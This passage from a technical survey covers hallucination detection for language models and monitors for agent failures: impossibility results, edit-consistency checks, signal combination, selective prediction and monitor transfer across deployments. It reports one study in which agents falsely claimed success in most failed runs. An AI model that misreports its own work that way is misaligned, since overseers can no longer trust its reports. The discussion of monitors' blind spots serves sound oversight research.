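These theorems describe what happens after an unlimited number of examples, but a working detector needs a much stronger guarantee. There is no limit on how long the detector may give wrong verdicts, and its users can't tell when it has stopped. The method that uses labelled errors also waits for the exact false statement to appear rather than learning to recognise new errors, and one true statement mislabelled as false could cause a permanent false alarm.

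The verdict is also about the model as a whole, specifically whether it can ever produce a false statement, and we already know that every current language model can. The impossibility is therefore less discouraging for a company, which needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong. In the numbered example, a detector that accepts every statement makes at most one mistake among infinitely many statements, but it still fails under the theorem because it can't tell whether that mistake exists.

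The proof presents examples in an adversarial order, but random examples don't solve the underlying problem. Charikar and colleagues explain that if a collection can't be identified in the limit, no learner that receives random examples can achieve an error rate guaranteed to fall to zero. They also show that, in the numbered example, a learner allowed two guesses can always include the right one by keeping "all true" as one guess and "the first statement not yet seen is false" as the other. This doesn't help a detector, because the two guesses lead to opposite verdicts on the model.

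Extra information can help without marking any statement as false. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, attach a sequence of colours to each correct example. They prove that k + 1 colours are enough to make any countable collection over an alphabet of k symbols identifiable. In the numbered example, it would be enough to colour every example green if all the statements are true and red if one is false. A learner that sees red guesses that the first missing statement is the false one, and this guess eventually becomes correct.

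The colours work because whoever assigns them knows the right set. The researchers compare them to comments in program code and written reasoning steps, which can make examples easier to learn from. Their theorem proves that suitable annotations exist for every collection, but not that the comments and reasoning in real training data are suitable.

Comparisons between statements are a less dependable substitute for labels. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study pairs in which exactly one item is correct and the learner doesn't know which. If only one statement is false, every pair contains it, so the pairs {7, 51} and {51, 90} are enough to identify statement 51. But suppose the true statements are either all the odd-numbered ones or all the even-numbered ones. The pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on fit both possibilities, whereas a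 single statement known to be true would show which is right.

### Errors that survive an edit

A detector can also change the question in a way that should change the answer by a known amount, and check whether it does. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) work out which errors this check misses when vision-language models answer questions about charts.

Let a be the correct answer for a chart and e(a) the model's answer, so that e describes the model's error. An edit to the chart's data changes the correct answer to φ(a). If the model makes the same kind of error on the edited chart, it answers e(φ(a)). The detector doesn't know a, so it applies the expected change to the model's original answer, which gives φ(e(a)). It raises no flag when

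e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a))

The error and the edit commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result.

Suppose a model reading a chart with five bars, labelled A to E, always confuses A with B. The tallest bar is A, so the model answers B. The table shows the results of three checks. The cycle renames A as B, B as C, C as D, D as E and E as A.

| Edit | Correct answer | Model's answer | Answer the detector expects | Flag? |
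|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ask again | A | B | B | No |
| Swap labels A and B | B | A | A | No |
| Cycle all five labels | B | A | C | Yes |

There are 5! = 120 ways to match five labels with five labels, including the correct one. A matching commutes with the swap if it either leaves A and B alone or exchanges them. It can rearrange the other three labels in any of six ways, so 2 × 6 = 12 matchings commute with the swap. If a matching commutes with the cycle, what the model calls A determines what it calls B, C, D and E, so there are only five such matchings, one for each possible reading of A. Only the correct matching commutes with both, so every consistent label error can be detected by at least one of the two checks when the swap and the cycle are used separately.

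These counts include only errors that go undetected whatever the correct answer is. On a single question, the detector can miss more errors. Suppose the model reads A as B, B as C and C as A. If A is the tallest bar, the model answers B before the cycle and C after it, which is the change the detector requires. The detector would catch this error on a question whose correct answer is C, because the model would answer A before the cycle and D after it, instead of the required B.

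Asking the same question again is an edit that changes nothing, so φ(a) = a. Both sides of the equation are then e(a), and every error passes the check. Changing a chart's colours or fonts has the same result, because the correct answer stays the same. Adding such a check to other edits doesn't reduce the set of undetectable errors. These results apply only if the model's error is the same every time.

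For numerical answers, Khanbayov and Kurban consider errors of the form e(a) = αa + β, where the model multiplies the right number by α and adds β. Multiplying the chart's data by a constant reveals any added amount, and adding a constant to the data reveals any wrong multiplier. For example, if a bar has height 10 and the model doubles every value, it answers 20. If we triple the bar's height, the model answers 60, which is three times its first answer, so the detector misses the error. If we instead add 5 to the height, a consistent answer would be 25, but the model answers 30, so the detector catches the error. Together, the two edits detect every error of this form, provided the data is multiplied by a number other than 1 and the added constant isn't 0.

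### Testing the edits on real models

The main test used 900 generated charts and the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 97 of them, the model gave a wrong answer that stayed mostly the same when the researchers changed the chart's style. At a false-alarm rate of 14%, a detector using several edits caught 53.6% of these errors, while token probability caught 25.8%. Semantic entropy caught 25.6% of a smaller sample of 39 errors.

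Multiplying the chart's data exposed 57 of 64 errors and adding a constant to it exposed 48 of 64, but swapping labels exposed only 2 of 31. Changing the axis range, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, exposed 13 of 97, although in theory it should expose none. So the assumption that the model makes exactly the same error on every version of a chart is only approximately true.

In a separate test on 150 charts with six labels, a cycle flagged 44.0% and a swap 5.3%, which supports using cycles. Khanbayov and Kurban present this eightfold difference as a close match to the theory, in which the swap leaves 48 arrangements undetectable and the cycle leaves 6. The match is a coincidence, because 48 and 6 are counts of missed errors, while the test measured detection rates. If all 720 arrangements of six labels were equally likely, the swap would catch about 93% and the cycle about 99%.

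The paper's abstract also overstates the limits of swaps. It claims that no collection of swaps can detect every label error, but the proof covers only repeated swaps of the same two labels. With five labels, three separate checks that swap A with B, B with C, and C with D are enough to detect every label error, because an error that commutes with all three swaps must leave every label where it is.

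Real mistakes may also follow neither pattern. The researchers sorted 200 wrong answers by hand, and all of them fit one of the two classes, with 151 numerical errors and 49 label errors. This is weak evidence that the classes cover every error, because any single wrong number equals the right number plus some constant. Testing whether a model adds the same constant consistently requires several of its answers.

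### What would make detection possible

All three impossibility proofs rely on pairs of situations that the detector can't tell apart, but they differ in what the detector observes and in what would help it.

| Detector | What it observes | What it can't distinguish | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a model's text | The question and the reply | A true claim from the same claim in a world where it is false | Information about the world, such as a search result |
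| Learns from correct statements | A growing list of true statements, and which statements the model produces | The set of all true statements from a smaller set that fits the examples so far | Labelled errors, or annotations chosen with knowledge of the right set |
| Compares answers before and after an edit | The model's answers and the expected change | A correct reader from one whose error commutes with every edit | An edit that doesn't commute with the error |

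More computing can't help with the Yamamoto question, because the missing information isn't in the text or the model. A detector limited to those sources has what Bajaj calls structural blindness. The chart detector can improve without outside facts, because whoever edits the data knows how the correct answer should change.

This advantage is hard to transfer to ordinary factual questions. If we replace "Australia" with "Brazil" in a question about capitals, no general rule turns the old answer into the new one. Negating a yes-no question does give a rule, since "yes" should become "no", but checking that rule can't catch a consistent error. With only two possible answers, the only consistent label error is to swap them, and swapping commutes with negation: the order in which the two are applied doesn't change the result. For example, a model that consistently treats Sydney as the capital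 of Australia answers yes when asked if it is the capital and no when asked if it is not. Both answers are wrong, but they satisfy the negation rule.

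## Combining token probabilities, sampled answers and probes

Many detectors combine several signals because one signal may catch an error that another misses. No rule for combining them can catch a wrong answer that produces the same combination of signal values as correct answers do, so the benefit of combining signals depends on how much the errors they miss differ.

### Rules for combining two detectors

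The simplest rule flags an answer if either of two detectors flags it. Suppose each detector catches 60% of errors and flags 5% of correct answers, and their hits and false alarms are independent. They both miss an error with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the rule catches 84% of errors. They both pass a correct answer with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75%. A stricter rule flags an answer only if both detectors do. It catches 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of errors and flags 0.25% of correct answers.

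| How the detectors overlap | Flag if either fires | Flag only if both fire |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hits and false alarms | 84% of errors, 9.75% false alarms | 36% of errors, 0.25% false alarms |
| Same hits, independent false alarms | 60% of errors, 9.75% false alarms | 60% of errors, 0.25% false alarms |
| Same hits and same false alarms | 60% of errors, 5% false alarms | 60% of errors, 5% false alarms |

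If two detectors miss the same errors, flagging an answer when either detector objects catches no additional errors and may nearly double the false alarms. Flagging an answer only when both object could still be useful, because it removes most false alarms when the two detectors' false alarms are independent.

Even with independent detectors, the rise from 60% to 84% overstates what the second one adds. Lowering a single detector's threshold also catches more errors and raises more false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, one detector catches about 73% of errors at the pair's false-alarm rate of 9.75%. The second detector then adds about 11 percentage points, rather than 24.

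Taking a weighted average of the scores before applying a threshold can dilute a strong warning from one of them. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. The answer gets an error score of 0 based on disagreement between samples, but 0.9 from a probe. With equal weights, its average is 0.45. A correct answer that scores 0.5 on both signals averages 0.5, so it looks riskier than the wrong answer.

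A logistic combination uses logistic regression, as many probes do, but its inputs are the detectors' scores instead of activations. It learns its weights from answers already marked right or wrong. It still ranks answers by a weighted sum, so it can also dilute a warning. But its weights can be negative, so it can reverse a misleading score, such as GPT-4o's P(True) on unanswerable questions. When the detectors were themselves trained, researchers call this stacking. The combination should then learn from scores on answers that the detectors did not train on. Otherwise, a probe that has memorised its training answers looks more reliable than it is and gets too much weight.

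Bouchard and Chauhan tuned a weighted average of scores in two ways. They either chose the weights that gave the highest AUROC and then chose a threshold, or chose weights and threshold together to maximise F1, which here combines precision and recall in identifying correct answers. They tested the weighted average on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, with 15 extra samples per question. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older model, it had a higher F1 than the best single score on one dataset (0.62 against 0.58 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K), the same F1 on two, and an F1 0.01 to 0.04 lower on three.

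This comparison puts the ensemble at a disadvantage, because the best single score differed between datasets and a user would not know in advance which to choose. The ensemble's main advantage may be that it does fairly well without that knowledge. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression, which did worse than most of its individual components. This is odd, because logistic regression can give a weight of zero to every score except the best one.

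### When every sample has the same meaning

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers fall into one group, whether they are right or wrong. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and whether token probabilities help when it does. They used seven datasets and four models, of which three came from OpenAI (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini) and one from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B). They usually drew ten answers per question, turned each into an embedding, and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough.

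Among questions with hallucinated answers, the share with only one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on Financial Summaries, where models summarise invented financial texts full of similar names and figures.

For these single-meaning cases, the researchers compared a token-probability score they call TopK:

U = average of Hᵢ + variance of ℓᵢ

Here Hᵢ is the average entropy over the most likely candidates for each token in answer i, and ℓᵢ is the average log-probability of the tokens in that answer. The score is high if the model spread probability across several candidate tokens or if its confidence varied between samples. On six of the seven datasets, the median score was higher for hallucinated cases than for correct ones. The exception was SQuAD, where models answer questions about a supplied passage.

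Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated single-meaning cases still scored below the median correct one. To catch them with this score, a detector would have to flag more than half of the correct single-meaning cases. An uninformative score would put about 50% of errors below that median, so the score is useful at 21% but not at 56%. The 56% must come from SQuAD, because on the other datasets the hallucinated cases had a higher median score than the correct ones, which puts fewer than half of them below the correct median.

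These percentages leave out errors that produced more than one group. The errors that both signals miss in this sense make up 8% to 20% of all hallucinated cases on AmbigQA and 21% to 50% on Financial Summaries.

The detector probably missed some of these errors because the grouping was coarse, not because they lie in a true blind spot. One wrong digit in a summary or on a cheque barely changes the embedding, so ten answers with different amounts could count as one meaning. Pawar and colleagues also tested von Neumann entropy, which uses the similarities between answers directly, without grouping them. With GPT-5.4, its AUROC was 0.750 on Financial Summaries and 0.774 on reading amounts from handwritten cheques, while standard semantic entropy scored 0.492 and 0.500. So the samples did differ, in ways that were lost in grouping. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, von Neumann entropy scored only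 0.468 and 0.581.

### What the combined detectors gained

Pawar and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two kinds of signal. Their "Gated" detector uses semantic entropy if the sampled answers fall into several groups, and a logistic classifier on token features if there is only one group. Their "Stacked" detector gives the semantic score, the number of groups and a larger set of token features to a single logistic classifier. The third, an existing method called CoCoA, needs no training and multiplies the negative log-probability of the main answer by its average dissimilarity to the samples. If every sample repeats an error word for word, the error therefore gets a score of zero, however improbable its words were.

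The table gives AUROCs for GPT-4.1-mini, with one version of each combined detector. It leaves out a seventh dataset, which had only 30 questions.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.508 | 0.747 | 0.687 | 0.619 | 0.763 |
| AmbigQA | 0.631 | 0.637 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.532 |
| Financial Summaries | 0.504 | 0.611 | 0.513 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
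| HotpotQA | 0.504 | 0.664 | 0.681 | 0.677 | 0.621 |
| SQuAD | 0.454 | 0.451 | 0.575 | 0.729 | 0.758 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.481 | 0.600 | 0.618 | 0.637 | 0.760 |

Stacked had or shared the highest AUROC in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.05 of the highest in 20. These counts somewhat overstate its performance because they use the best of its three versions in each case. On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one competitor's. On AmbigQA, Stacked did worse than either signal alone, which can easily happen when a classifier with many inputs is trained on fewer than 200 answers.

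Stacked made its largest gains over TopK on SQuAD and the cheques, and these seem to come more from extra measurements than from combining two uncertainty scores. On SQuAD, the most informative feature was response length. Correct answers there are short phrases copied from the passage, so length may reflect the task's format and not help on other tasks. On the cheques, the gap between the two most likely tokens could reveal doubt about a single digit. Extra measurements also helped on the finance and law questions, where using three candidates per token instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721 and Stacked's average from 0.634 to 0.741.

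The best method also changed with the false-alarm rate allowed. On AmbigQA, TopK caught the most errors at rates of 1% to 3%, and CoCoA caught the most at higher rates. Raising the allowed rate from 5% to 15% caught many more errors on SQuAD and the cheques but hardly any more on Financial Summaries.

### Answering only when the risk is low

A system can use a detector's score to decide whether to answer, which researchers call selective prediction. It answers if the score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

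Of the nine answers used earlier to explain thresholds, five are correct (with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30) and four are wrong (0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55). The four lowest scores all belong to correct answers, so the system can give 44% of the answers at 0% risk. Giving a fifth answer adds the wrong one scored 0.20 and raises the risk to 20%. Giving all nine raises it to 44%.

AUROC can hide large differences between these curves. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and we compare two invented detectors:

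- Detector A ranks all ten wrong answers as riskier than 81 of the 90 correct ones, but less risky than the other nine.
- Detector B ranks nine wrong answers as riskier than every correct one, but gives the tenth the lowest risk score of all.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.9. If at most 1% of the answers given may be wrong, A lets the system give 81 answers. B lets it give none, because the tenth error is always among the answers given and the error rate never falls below 1 in 91, or 1.1%. If the limit is 5%, B is better, with 94 answers against 85. One confident error can make a detector useless under a strict limit, even if its AUROC is 0.9.

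In practice, someone must choose the threshold on one set of answers and apply it to another. Target calibration error (TCE) measures how closely the resulting risk matches the target:

TCE = average of |R(α) − α|

Here α is the target risk and R(α) is the risk on new answers at the threshold that met the target on the first set. If targets of 10% and 20% produce actual risks of 18% and 17%, the TCE is (0.08 + 0.03)/2 = 0.055. The measure penalises a system even when its risk is below the target. It also takes little account of coverage, so a system that answers very few questions can score well.

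### Entropy and a probe under selective prediction

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to test a logistic combination of two scores. One was an uncertainty score such as semantic entropy. The other came from a probe that reads the activations just before the answer begins and estimates the chance that the answer will be correct. The study tested four models with three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA, with targets from 5% to 30%.

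Semantic entropy had a weakness that AUROC does not reveal. Many answers had zero or near-zero entropy, and some of them were wrong. A threshold must accept all the answers with zero entropy or none of them, so the risk can't fall below the error rate among those answers. Phillips and colleagues call this limit a risk floor. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, entropy-based methods could not bring the risk below 15% without abstaining on almost everything. Adding the probe lowered the floor because it gave different scores to answers with the same entropy.

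Two cases show how AUROC and practical performance can diverge. The "excess area" is the area under the risk–coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking. Lower values are better for both excess area and TCE.

| Model and dataset | Score | AUROC | Excess area | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | Semantic entropy | 0.811 | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| | With probe | 0.791 | 0.114 | 0.061 |
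| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| | With probe | 0.910 | 0.046 | 0.077 |

For Ministral, the combination had a lower AUROC but a better risk–coverage curve. For Qwen, it improved both but matched the targets less closely. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so the small TCE difference for Ministral could easily be due to chance.

Adding the probe raised AUROC less consistently than the paper describes. Adding it to semantic entropy raised AUROC in only five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the average fell from 0.763 to 0.758. Adding it to the average token log-probability raised AUROC in ten of the 12. Most of that gain came from the probe itself, because the combination never beat the probe alone by more than 0.015.

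The way Phillips and colleagues trained the combination may explain some of the losses. They trained it on the same answers as the probe, which they acknowledge makes the probe look somewhat too good. For Ministral on MedicalQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination 0.628, perhaps because it gave the probe most of the weight. On MedicalQA, where the models answered less than a quarter of the questions correctly, every method had a TCE of about 0.20 or more, so none could be trusted to keep to a target.

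### Signals that overlap

For very short answers, token probability and agreement between samples measure nearly the same thing, so a detector may gain little from using both. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tested this with a score based only on the entropy of the answer's first meaningful token. On PopQA and TriviaQA, with three models of seven to eight billion parameters, this score matched or slightly beat agreement between ten samples. The two scores were moderately to strongly correlated, and combining them raised AUROC only slightly.

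Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Confidence*, report better results from a similar pairing, which combines output uncertainty with a measure of how stable an answer stays over several randomised runs of the model. The combination beat strong uncertainty-only methods on three question-answering datasets, with larger gains on questions designed to cause hallucinations. It should still have trouble detecting a wrong answer that is both stable and confident, because neither measure would flag it.

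The mix of errors in a dataset also matters. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted errors into four types. They tested separately whether the model had the knowledge or could do the calculation it needed, then repeated the original question six times.

| Error type | Separate test | Original question, six repeats | Share on TriviaQA | Share on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
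| Wrong knowledge | The model favours a wrong answer | Not used | 47.6% | 7.2% |
| Knowledge deficit | The model has no clear preference | Not used | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Context distraction | The model passes | Wrong five or six times | 11.2% | 47.1% |
| Unstable inference | The model passes | Wrong two to four times | 2.4% | 20.0% |

The separate tests differ between datasets, so the shares are only roughly comparable. A few errors fit none of the types.

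Tong and colleagues designed a detector mainly for context distraction. In their example, a model must decide whether a musician is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway. The detector blocks one keyword at a time and measures how the model's preference between the two names changes. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the test. If "Warner Bros. Records" made the model favour Clapton, removing it may make the model prefer Stewart.

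On GSM8K, stacking the keyword detector with a probe raised AUROC by only 0.004 to 0.014 over the better of the two, perhaps because the detector already uses activations. Stacking it with SelfCheckGPT, which measures disagreement between samples, raised AUROC by 0.038, from 0.783 to 0.821. This fits the mix of errors on GSM8K, where many come from distraction and many others vary between samples. All three models used for the keyword test gave the same AUROC, but they scored the same answers, so the three results are not independent. The combination with SelfCheckGPT brought no gain on ScientistQA, the dataset of questions about scientists for which Tong and colleagues mainly developed the method.

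Combining features can also make detection worse. In another of their tests, on TriviaQA, adding ordinary activations to the keyword features in a single classifier lowered the AUROC for Qwen from 0.902 to 0.866.

### Signals that add coverage

Larger gains are more plausible when the detectors use different information. *Grounding Probes* (2026) combined a probe on a model's activations with LettuceDetect, a separate classifier that looks for unsupported words in the text. Both checked whether responses followed from supplied documents or data. LettuceDetect alone had an AUROC of 0.864, the probe 0.894 and the combination 0.924. The probe was much better on summaries (0.838 against 0.746), while LettuceDetect was slightly better on text written from structured data (0.897 against 0.880).

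Pooling different datasets can make such a gain look larger than it is. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 on seven pooled datasets for a detector that combines many signals, about 0.23 higher than semantic entropy alone. The detector's highest AUROC on any single dataset is 0.75, on TruthfulQA. Part of the 0.23 gain may come from recognising which dataset a question belongs to, much as the probe in the football and chemistry example scored well by recognising only the topic.

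A more direct test of coverage is to take only the answers that one signal rates as safe and measure whether another signal can find the errors among them. Wang (2026) did this in *Confidently Wrong* with questions about company filings from the FinQA dataset. Three models with eight or nine billion parameters answered each question, and Wang sampled eight more answers to compare with each original. An original answer counted as confident if all eight matched it. Between 5% and 19% of all answers were confident and wrong, depending on the model.

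Among the confident answers, the best of four output signals (three based on token probabilities, plus P(True)) had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62. A trained combination of all four did little better, at 0.54 to 0.65. A probe on the activations scored 0.70 to 0.77. Some of the probe's performance reflects surface features of the text, since a probe on an untrained network reached 0.63 in a smaller test. The probe's advantage over the output signals was largest when the model read the right figures but calculated wrongly, or gave the right number with the wrong sign.

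Wang then calculated how many errors a reviewer would find by checking the 20% of answers that each method rated as most suspicious. The two-stage method takes part of this 20% from the answers with the worst combined output scores and the rest from those with the worst probe scores.

| Model | Errors counted | P(True) | Four output signals | Probe | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | All | 37% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
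| | Confident only | 23% | 25% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 36% | 38% | 38% | 40% |
| | Confident only | 7% | 11% | 26% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | All | 32% | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| | Confident only | 22% | 22% | 33% | 34% |

Combining the output signals with the probe barely improved on the probe alone. For Llama, the combination found slightly more errors in total but far fewer confident ones, because tuning had assigned 80% of the budget to the output signals. Most of Llama's errors vary between samples, so a method tuned to find as many errors as possible will favour those. Anyone adding a probe to catch confident errors would need to measure recall on those errors separately.

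## Monitoring agents in different deployments

Researchers usually fit and test a detector on the same model and the same kind of question, but in practice either can change. This matters especially for agents, models that call tools such as a search engine or a database and read each result before choosing the next step. A change to an agent's model, tools or settings creates a new deployment, and a detector fitted to the old one may fail there.

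Agents rarely report their own failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) ran an agent on 361 tasks in desktop programs such as a browser and a spreadsheet. In the 71 runs that failed, the agent claimed success 64 times and never admitted failure. Those 64 claims were hallucinations, but studies of agents usually count every failed run, whether or not the agent said anything false.

### What the monitor measures

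Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested one monitor (a detector that runs while the agent works) across several models and agent frameworks. The monitor uses telemetry, a record of each step that anyone running the agent can collect without access to activations. In the basic version, a step produces 43 numbers:

- 32 summarise the text of the step. A fixed formula computes them from three-character sequences, so this needs no second model.
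- 4 summarise how improbable the model found its own tokens.
- 7 describe the action, including its type, how long it took, how much text it produced and whether it caused an error.

A later version adds eight measures of behaviour, such as how far the text has moved from the original task. When Dubey removed the token probabilities from four datasets, the monitor's average AUROC stayed the same to three decimal places. Kumar and colleagues also found that token probabilities did not help predict failed runs once run length was taken into account.

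### From healthy runs to an alarm

Dubey fits the monitor only on successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure, but someone must know which runs succeeded. The monitor is built around an echo-state network, whose fixed random connections mix each step's numbers with a fading trace of earlier steps. Fitting adjusts only the last layer, which predicts the next step's numbers. Fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network.

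The prediction error, measured relative to typical errors on healthy runs, is the step's surprise. A single surprising step may mean little, so the monitor keeps a running total, a method known as CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the standardised surprise at step t, and κ is an allowance subtracted at every step. Suppose κ is 0.5 and five steps have surprises of 0.2, −0.4, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.6. The running totals are 0, 0, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.9, so the total passes a threshold of 2.5 at the fifth step and triggers an alarm. A single surprise of 2.0 would raise the total only to 1.5, and ordinary steps would then bring it back down.

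The monitor keeps separate totals for text, token probabilities and actions, and uses the highest. Dubey sets the threshold above the peak totals of 95% of the healthy runs in a validation set, to allow 5% false alarms. Collecting and scoring the telemetry takes about a millisecond per step.

### Results by type of failure

Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The paper is inconsistent about how many of them involve live agents using real tools, giving 770 in one place and all of them in another. Dubey created most of the failures by breaking something partway through a run, so the step at which each of those failures began is known.

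On nine datasets from real agents, the monitor caught 48–100% of runs in which the agent repeated itself in a loop and 17–100% of those with a series of tool errors. On four of the five datasets that included abrupt goal changes, it caught 66–86% of them. It did much worse when the agent behaved normally but received bad content, catching at most 20% of runs in which a search returned the wrong document and 5–50% of those in which a tool returned garbled data.

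The number of steps left after the failure began also mattered. Dubey compared the echo-state monitor with a memoryless monitor that measures how far each step lies from typical healthy steps (the Mahalanobis distance). The echo-state monitor's running total needs time to grow, so its detection rate was only 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained, but 40 points higher when nine or more did.

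### Moving the monitor to another model

Dubey fitted the monitor on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to runs by Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and types of injected failure. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. When Dubey fitted it on Llama's own healthy runs, the AUROC was 0.885, so the Llama runs were not unusually hard to monitor.

Dubey calls the remedy recalibration, but it must involve more than moving the threshold, which could have reduced the false alarms but would have left the AUROC at 0.527. The monitor needed a new reference for healthy steps. Llama probably words and paces its steps differently from Qwen, so even its successful runs looked abnormal.

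The monitor also performed near chance when moved from Qwen2.5 7B to the 3B version. This is weaker evidence about transfer, because the monitor reached only 0.556 on the smaller model even after refitting. A monitor fitted for a deployment of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, reached 0.794.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Dubey also tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a benchmark from another research group, using 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs. The AUROC was 0.745, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch.

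This can happen in two ways, which need different remedies. In the simpler case, nearly all the scores fall below the threshold, as they did for the image detector LASTED, and lowering the threshold helps. Short runs could keep scores below the threshold here because the running total has less time to grow.

In the harder case, a few healthy runs score higher than every failure. If 6 of 100 healthy runs do so and the other 94 score below every failure, the AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold that allows at most five false alarms must lie above the scores of all the failures, so the detector catches none of them.

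Dubey does not report the share of healthy AFTraj-2K runs that the monitor flagged, which would help tell these cases apart. It is also unclear which healthy runs served as the reference. Dubey describes the result as ranking that transfers without new training, which is hard to reconcile with the near-chance result when only the model changed. If the reference came from AFTraj-2K itself, the result shows that the method works there, but not that a monitor fitted to one deployment works in another.

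The monitor's detection rate was low in large part because many runs ended soon after going wrong. About 61% of the failures ended within three steps of going wrong, and the monitor caught none of these. Only 53 failures had nine or more steps left, and it caught 50.9% of them, or about 27. Overall, it caught 4.8% of the 771 failures, or about 37, so nearly three quarters of its detections came from those 53 failures (7% of the total).

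In Kumar and colleagues' study, a threshold failed in the opposite direction. Their monitor also keeps a running total, but uses signals such as changes on the screen and phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning. With a threshold set on successful runs to allow 10% false alarms, it caught 42% of failures and flagged 6.6% of successes. On runs planned by a stronger model, its AUROC fell from 0.828 to 0.717 and its false-alarm rate tripled.

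### How well other detectors transfer

The loss was smaller in *Automata from Agent Traces*, where Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) predicted failure largely from the order in which agents take actions. They trained predictors on labelled runs from one of four models and tested them on the others, using the same customer-service tasks. The average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.877 when they trained and tested on the same model. The tools and tasks limit which sequences of actions are possible, so models may differ less in their sequences than in their wording or timing.

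However, some of that transfer may reflect the difficulty of the tasks. If all four models fail on the same hard tasks, a predictor that recognises those tasks will work on every model, just as a probe can score well by recognising only the topic. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this problem for pooled AUROCs in general, citing a predictor that scores 0.841 on a set of programming tasks using only information available before the agent starts.

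Changing the customer can affect a monitor as much as changing the agent. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested airline and retail service agents with a second model playing the customer. One of their monitors compares an agent's activations with those from successful runs, and another compares the text. When they replaced GPT-4o as the customer with a smaller open model, the text monitor's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 even though they refitted it on the new runs, so refitting doesn't always restore a signal. The activation monitor's AUROC rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

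Detectors for single answers show a similar range. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five models and tested them within and across six subjects, including law, science and computer code. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even a misjudged sentiment label. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. One classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so it tended to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones. But in one model, classifiers transferred well between law and science in both directions, scoring 0.873 and 0.845.

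Moving a probe between models is harder still, because one model's activations have no fixed counterpart in another's. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier trained on one model's raw activations scored about 0.47 to 0.52 on another's. Using relations between tokens instead raised the score to between 0.62 and 0.67. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored about 0.75 in the same comparison.

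Two other detectors kept more of their performance. The detector in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) scored 0.808 on average on models left out of its training, compared with 0.840 on familiar ones. When transferred between two datasets, it scored 0.744 in one direction and 0.634 in the other. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) describes a detector that beat a baseline using the new model's own confidence in 17 of 18 transfers between models on the same dataset. When both the model and the dataset changed, it no longer beat that baseline on average.

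| Study | What changed | AUROC in a matching setting | AUROC after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey | Agent's model | 0.885 | 0.527 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Agent's planner | 0.828 | 0.717 |
| Cho and colleagues | Agent's model | 0.877 | 0.786 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Subject of the questions | 0.783 | 0.563 |
| *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* | Model that wrote the text | 0.840 | 0.808 |

All five detectors lost some ranking ability, but the studies differ too much to isolate a cause. The losses seem smaller for detectors that use measurements with roughly the same meaning in both settings, such as the order of tool calls.

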